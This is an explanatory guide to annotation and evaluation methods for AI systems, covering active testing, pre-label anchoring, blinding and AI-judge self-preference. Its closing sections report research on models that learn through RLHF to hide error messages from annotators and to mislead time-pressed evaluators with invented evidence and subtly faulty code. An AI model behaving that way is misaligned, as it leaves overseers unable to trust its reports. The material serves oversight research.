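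Weighting makes the estimate more sensitive to errors among the easy answers. Two more errors there would raise it to 14%, while two more among the hard answers would raise it only to 12.4%. The more important limit is that weighting works only if every item had some chance of selection. A queue that always takes the most uncertain items would label only hard answers here and produce an estimated error rate of about 40%, and no weight could recover the easy answers it never sampled. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) suggests choosing an item at random some of the time, or turning the scores into probabilities and drawing from those. The platform then has to store each item's probability when it selects the item, because the model's scores change after every round.

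When the software draws items one at a time without putting them back, the remaining items' chances change too. Farquhar and colleagues derived a weight that allows for this:

weight = 1 + (N - M)/(N - m) × (1/((N - m + 1) × q) - 1)

N is the number of items in the pool, M is the number the team labels, m is the item's place in the order of selection, and q is the probability of choosing it at that step. Suppose the team labels 100 of 1,000 items. The first item chosen gets a weight of 0.55 if its probability of selection was twice the average, and 1.90 if it was half the average. If every item is equally likely to be chosen at each step, or if the team labels the whole pool, all the weights are 1.

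Farquhar and colleagues found that the same correction could improve training for simple models such as linear regression but could be useless or even harmful for neural networks. A team can therefore weight its test items without weighting its training items.

If the results are weighted correctly, choosing test items actively can be more efficient than choosing them at random. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 models on text classification. A model that needed little compute, given a few labelled examples in its prompt, predicted which items the tested model was likely to do badly on, and the software favoured those items. The error in the estimated performance fell by a median of 32% compared with random selection. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports that its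 method reduced mean squared error by up to 28% with 70 labels. Mean squared error under random selection is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so a 28% reduction is equivalent to having about 97 random labels.

Berrada and colleagues' method failed on one dataset, which had many wrong labels. Weighting is naturally vulnerable to such labels. If both models are confident and right about an item, the software gives it a low chance of selection and therefore a large weight. If the item's recorded label is wrong, the correct answer counts as a serious error, and the weight multiplies that error.

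A random sample is simpler for most teams. An example configuration in Potato's *Productivity features*, a guide to an older version of the platform, selects 50% of items at random, partly so that the team can take its test data from them. The current guide's examples use 10% to 20%. If a project has 3,000 labels and a model is right about 80% of the time, a 50% share gives 1,500 random items and a margin of error of about two percentage points, while a 10% share gives 300 items and a margin of 4.5 points.

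Even a random share can be biased if the software draws it from the items left in the queue. In the example above, once active learning has removed 100 hard answers, only 11% of the remaining pool is hard, down from 20%. A random sample drawn at that point would give an estimated error rate of about 9%. It is safest to draw the test set at random before the loop starts and keep it out of the queue. If the team adds random items later, it should mark them in the record and treat them as a sample of the remaining pool.

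### Dividing the work between people and AI

The same confidence scores can determine whether an item needs a person. Potato has an optional routing rule with three ranges. If a language model's confidence is above 0.9, Potato keeps the model's label, and a person checks a sample of these labels (20% in the documentation's example). If confidence is between 0.5 and 0.9, a person labels the item. Below 0.5, a person labels it with the model's suggestion on screen. If confidence means the probability of the model's preferred answer, it can't fall below 0.5 on a yes/no question, so the last range would never apply to such questions.

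Suppose the model is more than 90% confident about 6,000 of 10,000 answers and is right on 95% of those. People label the other 4,000 and check a random 1,200 of the model's labels, so they look at 5,200 answers instead of 10,000. The checks find about 60 of the model's 300 errors, leaving about 240 in the dataset. Spot checks at this rate are a poor way to clean the labels, but they are enough to estimate the model's error rate to within about 1.2 percentage points.

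The 0.9 threshold saves work safely only if the model's confidence is accurate. Before using it, a team can have people label a random sample at each confidence level and count how often the model is right. The team should also look at what the errors have in common. If the 240 remaining errors are all veiled threats that the model labels harmless with high confidence, a classifier trained on the data will learn to let them through. Active learning won't correct this, because those items never reach the human queue.

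A platform could also choose which person gets each item. Mortágua tested software that ranks annotators by their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. This led to fewer labelling errors than using past accuracy alone, and improved the trained models by a smaller amount. But the annotators were simulated, and the simulation assumed that fatigue made them less accurate, so the benefit of considering fatigue was partly built in. A real platform would also have to find out how tired its annotators were.

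## Showing annotators a model's suggestion

A model that orders the queue can also suggest answers. Annotators see these suggestions, called pre-labels, before or while they answer. Pre-labels can save time and point out things that people miss. They can also cause anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see, and automation bias, in which they accept a computer's output without checking it properly. Models help annotators in four main ways.

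| Form of help | What it saves | How it can pull the answer towards the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-filled answer | Entering the answer | Accepting it takes less effort than changing it |
| Highlighted passage | Searching a long text | Annotators may skip the parts without highlights |
| Critique of the output | Finding and describing faults | Annotators may accept an invented fault, or miss one that the critique leaves out |
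| Chat assistant | Looking up facts and unfamiliar terms | The assistant may give its own verdict along with the facts |

### Checking an AI's figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a claim above it such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and marked the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the claims themselves and knew the right values from expert labels.

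They randomly varied whether the first three claims were all right or all wrong, whether people who rejected a value had to type the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee. They then scored everyone on the other seven tables, where four claims were wrong and three were right.

When people had to type a correction, they rejected fewer claims and accepted more wrong ones, as expected from motivated misreporting. But they also rejected fewer correct claims, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). For accuracy to rise by two points even though people missed more errors, the share of correct claims they rejected must have fallen by about five points or more. Perhaps some people looked in the table for the correct value and found that the AI's was right. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because it disappeared when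 the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

Beck and colleagues propose having one group of annotators judge the model's suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more work than accepting it. That would remove the reason to accept errors, but it might also bring back some of the needless rejections.

The bonus and the quality of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference. The type of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of values with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that didn't fit the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. One correct value looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the accounting rules, and only 21% of people accepted it. Human checkers are therefore most likely to miss errors that look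 plausible, and a bonus doesn't help when they lack the knowledge to judge a value.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like the half who viewed AI more favourably. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptics may explain their results. The mix of items also favoured sceptics, because four of the seven scored claims were wrong. If 95% of suggestions were right, sceptics would have fewer errors to catch and more correct suggestions to reject by mistake, so their advantage could disappear.

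The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how far the suggestions moved people's answers.

### Suggestions on subjective questions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) did include such a group. In the study, 350 crowdworkers used the Potato platform to produce 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. The main dataset had 200 excerpts of New Yorkers talking about vaccines and the pandemic, and annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each of four conditions: no suggestions, a list of GPT-4's suggested labels, the same list with a note that it came from AI, and suggested labels already highlighted among the answer options.

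The suggestions saved no time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although some of the extra time probably went to an added question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on hidden comprehension questions, which people failed about 12% of the time across all conditions.

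The share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of annotators chose rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them. Telling annotators that an AI had made the suggestions didn't prevent the increase. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A researcher could draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels. For example, "basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination when annotators worked without suggestions, and they applied it to 4 excerpts. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19.

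This doesn't prove that the labels got worse. Annotators who have to consider 20 labels can easily overlook some, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded them of labels that applied. The unassisted annotators also agreed with one another moderately at best, so their majority vote is an uncertain standard. Without an independent right answer, the experiment can't show how often people should have moved towards the model.

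### Grading a model against its own suggestions

The shift becomes a clear problem when a team uses the labels to test the model that suggested them. Schroeder and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. They tested two models, and each scored higher against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions than against labels from unassisted annotators, although the model itself had not changed. GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, and Llama 3.1's, in a separate test, rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

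This circularity can also make the less accurate model score higher. Suppose model A is right on 70% of yes/no items and model B on 75%, and they make their mistakes independently. Annotators see A's suggestions, adopt them without thinking on a random 30% of items, and give the right answer on the rest. Measured against these labels, A scores 79% and B scores 70.5%.

- A's measured accuracy is 79% (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7), because A always agrees with its own suggestions.
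- B agrees with A on 60% of items (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25), so its measured accuracy is 70.5% (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.75).

The worse model scores more than eight points higher. Taking the suggestions from a third model would avoid giving A this direct advantage, but models often make similar mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels and only 0.44 against people's. Labels shifted towards GPT-4's would therefore probably inflate Llama's score too.

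### Marking errors in translations

The best evidence for pre-labels comes from machine translation, where annotators mark each error in a translation as minor or major and may then give an overall score. This work is slow, and in the field's main 2026 evaluation, 383 annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems, according to figures in *In the Blind* (2026).

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) had GPT-4 mark likely errors before professional translators began evaluating the translations. They deliberately had it mark too much, because deleting a false mark is quicker than searching for a missed error. The translators then edited the marks and scored each translation from 0 to 100 without seeing a suggested score.

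When annotators saw GPT-4's error marks, the average time per passage fell by about 10%, from 58 seconds to 52. The time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but mostly because GPT-4 had supplied so many of the marks. The finished annotations contained 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 without assistance. Scores were also about five points lower, perhaps because the marks drew attention to faults. The lower scores matter little when a team ranks systems that were all annotated with assistance, but they would distort a comparison with last year's unassisted scores.

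To check for blind trust, the researchers damaged some translations and made sure GPT-4's marks didn't cover the damage. Translators who saw the marks noticed the damaged words 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those who didn't. But they scored the damaged version below the original in only 76% of cases, compared with 86% for translators without the marks. The marks evidently didn't stop people from reading the rest of the text, but they may have made the scores less sensitive to errors GPT-4 hadn't marked.

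Annotators' scores also agreed more closely with each other when they had assistance, but this is weak evidence of better scoring because everyone started from the same marks. The assisted scores for individual passages matched a separate expert evaluation slightly better than the unassisted scores did, which is stronger evidence. But the AI-assisted method ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, as did GPT-4's own error marks. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of bias towards systems built on the same model, and advise against using such data to evaluate automatic metrics.

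In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators sets of error marks without saying whether the marks were the translator's own from earlier, a colleague's or software's. Translators left 81–83% of their own marks unchanged, 62–67% of their colleagues' and about 48% of the software's. They also marked roughly two new errors for every one the software had marked. They seem to have checked the marks carefully, since they couldn't use the source of a mark to decide whether to trust it.

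The researchers then needed a standard that the software hadn't influenced, so they used marks that people had made and that the same people or others had revised, all without AI. Translators who started from the software's marks generally came closer to this standard than those who started from nothing, and shared suggestions can't explain the improvement. The translators who had the software's marks also took 12% less time for Chinese–English and 2% less for English–German.

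The study also tested how much translators trusted the marks by adding false ones to words in which no one had found an error. Translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German, and one translator left 78.8% unchanged. A team should therefore look at individual annotators as well as the average. Riley and colleagues point out that the results may not carry over to less experienced annotators or worse software.

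Human checks are still necessary with newer models. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that people agree with one another significantly more than models agree with people on where errors occur.

### Critiques

A critique explains what is wrong with an output, but the annotator still makes the judgment. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early system for writing such critiques. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, described each bug, and rated critiques of the altered code. Because the bugs were known, it was easier to tell a useful critique from one that only sounded right.

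CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience in Python and spent about 50 minutes reviewing each piece of code. When contractors started from a CriticGPT critique that they could edit, they wrote more complete reviews than they did alone. The edited reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than the reviews contractors wrote alone.

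OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second annotators rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison overstates the effect of showing a critique, because the first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some people may also have accepted unjustified criticism. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether catching more bugs led to a better chatbot, and they warn that critic models could introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

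Later work supports both the benefit and the worry. *ExCritique* (2026) reports a controlled study in which people using an interactive tool to critique AI-generated explanations found more faulty examples than people using a baseline tool. But when everyone reads the same critique, their opinions may converge. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four reviewers read the same AI critique of a research paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages were close, but the reviewers who read the critique disagreed much less. Four ratings are too few to establish an effect, but larger studies could look for the same pattern.

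Reviewers who consult a chatbot on their own may also pick up its tendencies. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that recent models draw many of their criticisms from papers' appendices. Fewer than 10% of the weaknesses listed by human reviewers used to come from appendices, but the share rose to 27.6% after those models came out. Nobody assigned reviewers to use or avoid a chatbot, so other changes in papers or reviewing could have contributed. An assistant built into the platform would at least let a team store the conversation and compare it with the annotator's answer.

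### Evidence without a verdict

Annotators may come to defer to an AI that gives a persuasive explanation along with its answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this risk as being "spoon-fed". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of an explanation cause this deference. Crowdworkers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini, with help from an AI that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of this output.

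The analysis focused on 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI was right on only 60.5% of these, which left room for people to improve on it. The version that worked best showed only the search results and quotations. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Also showing the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than the unassisted group when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

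The advantage of evidence alone is plausible, but the statistical support is modest. Overall accuracy was 73.3% with evidence and 69.3% without (p = 0.023). If none of the nine kinds of help had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still produce a p-value that low about 19% of the time. In a later round, after the pool of annotators had gained experience, evidence no longer helped and the most complete version of the output reduced accuracy. Jain and colleagues conclude that a team has to keep adjusting the help to its annotators' skill.

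Other experiments also found that a model's help is most useful when the model is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which the model was unsure. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right but did not rise significantly where it was wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court cases in which the defendant had not responded. The AI was more accurate than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement, and reviewers gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its mistakes. Showing annotators the model's verdict therefore makes the most sense when the task has a right answer and the model is usually more accurate than they are. When the task is to record annotators' preferences, the model's answer cannot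 replace theirs, however accurate the model is.

### Answering before the suggestion appears

A platform can lock in the annotator's answer before showing the model's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labelled texts for clues about their authors, did this to avoid anchoring. An expert later reviewed items on which people and models had disagreed and found that the annotators' labels were usually right, but that the annotators had often missed about half of the labels that applied. For example, the model recognised "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but the annotators missed it. Showing the suggestion second can recover such labels without influencing the first answer.

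Reviewers in *Tampered ML* (2026) worked in a similar order. They compared an experiment from a published paper with a version containing a deliberately added flaw and chose the one they thought sounder. They then saw the flaw and judged whether it was real and important. The first answer shows whether reviewers notice the flaw unprompted, and the second shows whether they accept it once it is pointed out.

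The platform must keep the annotator's answers from both before and after the suggestion, because overwriting the first destroys the independent judgment. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the suggestion caused the change. Riley and colleagues found that translators marked 30% to 41% more errors when they simply went over their own marks again. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that controls for this effect. Fifty students will submit a locked review of a manuscript, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time.

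If annotators answer before seeing the model's suggestion, most of the time saved by a pre-filled answer is lost, because they still do the whole task themselves. This method suits test sets and contested questions better than routine work such as drawing boxes around cars.

### Measuring the pull

Annotators who keep 85% of a model's suggestions may not have been influenced by them, because they might have given the same answers anyway. *ROBoto2* (2025), which presents a tool for assessing the reliability of clinical trials, acknowledges that the tool's developers can count the changes experts make to the model's output but can't measure how seeing that output affected the experts.

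Comparing people's choices with and without suggestions shows how much the suggestions influence them. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which participants showed little bias when they chose between job candidates on their own, but followed a severely biased AI's recommendations about 90% of the time.

An annotation platform can build in the same comparison by withholding the suggestion on a random share of items and storing what the model would have suggested. Suppose a project withholds the suggestion on 1,000 of its 5,000 yes/no items, and the model is right on 75% of all items. Experts also label a random sample from each group, so the team can estimate the figures in the last four rows.

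| | Suggestion withheld | Suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Annotator's answer matches the model's | 70% | 85% |
| Match when the model is right | 84% | 94% |
| Match when the model is wrong | 28% | 58% |
| Annotator is right | 81% | 81% |
| Majority of three annotators is right | 90% | 84% |

Showing annotators the model's suggestions raised their agreement with it from 70% to 85%. The margin of error on that 15-point increase is about three points if the answers are independent. Without suggestions, 30% of answers would have differed from the model's, so the suggestions brought half of those into agreement.

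Individual annotators are right 81% of the time in both groups, so checking average accuracy would not reveal a problem. But the suggestions change which mistakes people make. The share of wrong labels that match the model's wrong answer rises from 37% when the suggestion is hidden to 76% when it is on screen. Annotators who see the suggestion therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and a majority vote corrects fewer of them. *JABER* (2026) notes that a quality check that treats such annotators as independent can become overconfident and accept a wrong label.

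A team has to choose at random which items to show without suggestions. Potato's routing rule, for example, shows suggestions for the items on which the model is least confident, so comparing those with the other items would mix the effect of the suggestions with the effect of difficulty. Even with random selection, annotators may learn patterns in the suggestions they see and apply them to the other items, which would make the comparison underestimate the suggestions' influence. In a long project, a team can check for this by having a few randomly chosen annotators work without any suggestions.

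A team can plant wrong suggestions to measure how often each annotator accepts a known error. The planted errors should resemble the model's real ones, since participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught wrong digits far more often than misapplied definitions. The team should also plant omissions, as Zouhar and colleagues did, because an annotator who deletes every false highlight may still ignore the text between highlights. Planted errors can also make annotators less likely to accept the model's other suggestions. In Zouhar and colleagues' study, translators accepted 84% of GPT-4's marks just before a damaged passage but 73% just after one. The team also has to remove the planted errors from the finished dataset.

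These checks are possible later only if the platform records what was on the screen. A stored prediction isn't enough, because the annotator may never have seen it. The platform should store the suggestion, the version of the model that made it, whether and when it appeared, and the annotator's answers before and after. A team can then build its test set from items labeled without suggestions. In the example, with one label per item, the model's measured accuracy would be 85% if annotators saw its suggestions and 70% if they didn't. Its true accuracy is 75%, so the 70% figure is too low, but that error comes from annotators' own mistakes, which a majority vote can reduce.

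## What annotators are shown and what is hidden from them

Besides a model's suggestion, the stored record may include the name of the model that wrote an answer, other people's labels and the batch the item came from. Any of these can appear on an annotator's screen. Blinding means hiding such information from annotators because it could sway their judgment.

Argilla lets a project's author register facts, called metadata properties, that annotators can see by default. Argilla's *Work with metadata* explains that setting `visible_for_annotators` to False limits a property to owners and administrators. The default is True, both there and in the newer reference page, *Metadata Properties*. Registered properties can also be used for filtering and sorting. If an author registers "source model" and changes nothing else, annotators can find out which model wrote each answer. An optional tool that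 calculates text statistics, such as length and readability, also shows its results to annotators by default.

This default is convenient for facts that help annotators, such as the price of a product they have to categorise. Other facts are better hidden in most projects.

| Stored fact | How it could sway an annotator |
|---|---|
| Source model | A well-known name raises expectations |
| Author (human or AI) | People may mark down AI writing or excuse a person's mistakes |
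| Earlier labels | Agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing |
| A model's score | A high score hints at the expected answer |
| Experimental condition | Someone who knows which version is new may look for improvements |
| Batch or date | Later answers seem likely to come from a better model |

### The same text under different labels

Researchers can easily test the effect of naming the author by changing the label and leaving the text alone. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) paired human-written texts with versions by three chatbots, using 600 pairs for each of three tasks. Crowdworkers chose the better text in each pair. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels ("Human Generated" and "AI Generated"), and a third saw the same labels swapped. The table shows how often crowdworkers chose the text that a person had actually written.

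| Task | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an encyclopedia introduction readable | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summarising a news article | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Arguing for a position | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Correct labels raised the share of choices that went to the human texts by 15 to 16 percentage points. The abstract's figure of more than 30% is the relative increase. In the first task, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to the unlabelled choices would score the AI texts only 0.05 higher than the human texts. A model fitted to the choices made with correct labels would score the human texts 0.6 higher than the AI texts, even though the texts were the same.

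Before choosing, members of the unlabelled group had to guess which text a person had written, so they were already thinking about authorship and weren't entirely blind.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, avoided this by not mentioning AI to their blind group. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version in each style. Each of 556 people judged five pairs, choosing the passage that better matched the named style. They picked GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels.

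The difference between correct and swapped labels was 13.7 points, compared with 32 to 37 points in Zhu and colleagues' three tasks. Labels may affect judgments less when the question is about a particular style than when it is about which text is better, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure. The labels in the Queneau experiment also named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of the effect on people could come from a famous author's name.

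One of the 30 styles had a rule that anyone could check, a ban on the letter "e". GPT-4 broke it nine times. People chose its version in 12 of 31 cases when it was labeled correctly and in 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human-written, so there is no sign that they excused the violations because they thought a person wrote the text. The numbers are very small, but a label plausibly matters less when the annotator can check the criterion directly.

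Haverals and Martin ran the same test on 13 AI models acting as judges, and the labels swayed them much more. The models chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels. The effect persisted when the names were replaced with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The researchers ran this check only on the models. In a second experiment, the judges also explained their choices. When a judge's explanations under both sets of labels covered how well the texts followed the rules of a style, its argument switched to favouring the other text in 30% of cases. Teams that use AI judges should therefore hide the labels from them too.

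Neither experiment tested how people react to the names of two competing AI models, which is the more common situation when a company compares chatbots. A brand name might have a weaker effect than the word "human", or a stronger one among people who already have a favourite.

### Blind voting

Public leaderboards now count only blind votes. Arena, a website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes, shows a visitor answers from two unnamed models and reveals the names immediately after the vote. Only votes cast while the models are anonymous affect the official rankings. Visitors can also chat with models they have picked by name, but the site's team, writing under its earlier name, LMArena, says votes from those conversations don't count towards any leaderboard.

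Revealing the models' names after each vote makes the site more interesting to use, but it also gives regular visitors practice at recognising each model's style. A paid annotation project doesn't need to do this and can hide the names until the work is over.

Blind votes can still reward style. Arena fits its votes with a Bradley-Terry model and adds terms for features of style. If length were the only such feature, the formula would be:

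P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B + w × d)))

Here d is the difference in length and w is the advantage from extra length. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a gap of 0.41. If A's answers are longer, and that much extra length would win 57% of votes between otherwise equal models, length accounts for 0.28 of the gap. Based on the remaining 0.12, A would be expected to win 53% of votes at equal length. If a longer answer won because it was more complete, the correction removes credit for that too.

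### What hiding the name leaves in place

The limits of blinding are clearest for AI judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, without seeing who had written them. To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers compared the ranks that different judges gave the same answer:

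self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges - rank from the model that wrote it

If the other models rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the self-preference is 2 positions. Self-preference averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight models favoured their own answers. On a subset of 200 questions, the researchers repeated the ranking with every answer's source named. Self-preference was 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown, so hiding the names did not reduce it.

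Ansari and colleagues suggest that models favour their own answers because they respond to the style, formatting and reasoning habits in them. A model may do this without recognising an answer as its own, because it writes in the way it rates highly. Length is unlikely to be the explanation. Doubling an answer's length improved its rank by 1.3 places, but models favoured their own answers less when those were longer than usual. The researchers recommend panels of judges from different model families. Their review by physicians is unfinished, so it isn't yet clear which judges' rankings are closest to doctors'.

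The study had no human judges, but a person who uses one chatbot every day might also come to prefer its layout, and hiding the chatbot's name wouldn't remove that preference either.

A project can also reveal the source by accident. A file name such as `new_model_017.png` may appear under an image or in the browser's address bar. An answer may name the company that made the model. If a team loads all the old model's answers before the new model's, annotators can tell the source from an item's place in the queue. Any drift in their standards over the session also looks like a difference between the models.

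Fixed positions cause the same two problems. If the new model's answer is always on the left, an annotator who notices this knows the source of every answer. Even if nobody notices, any habit of choosing one side benefits one model. Suppose two models are equally good and annotators pick the left answer out of habit in 10% of cases. The model on the left then wins 55% of the time (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1). As with question order, the remedy is to randomise the side and record it. Ansari and colleagues randomised the order of the eight answers, estimated the effect of each position, and subtracted it.

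A simple way to check blinding is to ask annotators to guess the source. In Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled groups, people guessed correctly about half the time for two of the tasks and 57% of the time for the summaries. Printed labels shifted the summary results by about 19 points in either direction. If guesses had the same effect, the human summaries would gain about 2.6 points (0.14 × 19), because correct guesses outnumbered wrong ones by 14 percentage points. This is probably an upper limit, since a guess is less certain than a label. Asking for the guess after the last item is best, because asking earlier could draw attention to the source while people are still judging.

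### When the annotator sees too little

Hiding the wrong information from annotators can be worse than hiding nothing. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF teaches an AI agent when annotators see only part of what happened. In one example, an agent sets up software on a computer and the annotator sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics card, gaining 10 points if it succeeds and losing 5 if it fails. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, and the annotator would take off another point for a failure hidden this way.

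A log that mentions only the driver now has two possible explanations. Either the agent never tried to install CUDA, or it tried, failed and discarded the error. The annotator can only judge the average:

apparent value = sum of (probability of each explanation, given the log) × (its true value)

If the annotator considers the two explanations equally likely, the apparent value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-5), or -2.

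| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | One success | 1 | -2 |
| CUDA failed, error reported | One success, one error | -4 | -4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | One success | -5 | -2 |

The hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes, but to the annotator it looks two points better than the reported failure. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the annotator prefers the hidden failure 88% of the time, while an annotator who could see everything would prefer it only 27% of the time.

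RLHF therefore favours an agent that always discards errors. If installation succeeds half the time, reporting errors earns 3.5 points on average, while discarding them appears to the annotator to earn 4.5 but really earns 3. The annotator in this example is already quite suspicious, but with these values RLHF would favour reporting only if the annotator thought a silent log had more than a 5/6 (about 83%) chance of hiding a failure.

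Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent's behaviour scores better because it makes annotators overestimate its work. Extremely suspicious annotators create a different problem, overjustification, in which the agent gives up some real value to show them what it did. In the second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, an add-on for calculations. A successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent produces a long report that the annotator would rather not read.

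Suppose the NumPy installation works half the time and including the long report loses 1 point. If the annotator thinks there is more than a 30% chance that silence means success, RLHF favours an agent that skips NumPy, because a silent log looks good and an attempt might fail visibly. Below 30%, RLHF favours the long report. The best behaviour is to install NumPy quietly, but training doesn't select it in either case. Telling annotators to be more suspicious would only shift the agent from skipping NumPy to writing the long report, whereas a one-line confirmation in the log would solve the problem.

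The researchers proved a more general result for cases where the same events always produce the same display. If RLHF settles on behaviour that isn't truly the best, and the best behaviour is not also optimal according to the annotators' feedback, the learned behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more labels from the same display would not fix the problem.

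Developers could try to correct for what annotators can't see by modelling their beliefs. This led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations. It failed in a version of the CUDA example, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. The simulations also gave the algorithm the annotator's exact beliefs, which no real team would know. Lang and colleagues mention the more practical possibility of combining cheap judgments from a partial view with some expensive ones from a full view.

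These examples are deliberately simple and use simulated annotators. They show that RLHF can reward hidden failures, but not how often this happens in real projects.

### Convincing an evaluator who is short of time

Annotators can also miss information they have been shown. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work before and after RLHF, without telling them which version produced it. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes and could consult the story. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run tests.

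The story task had two versions, each with a different reward model. In all three experiments, evaluators approved the model's work more often after training, but its correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task | Increase in approval | Wrong work accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
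| Stories, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Some of the model's faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on tests. In the story task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

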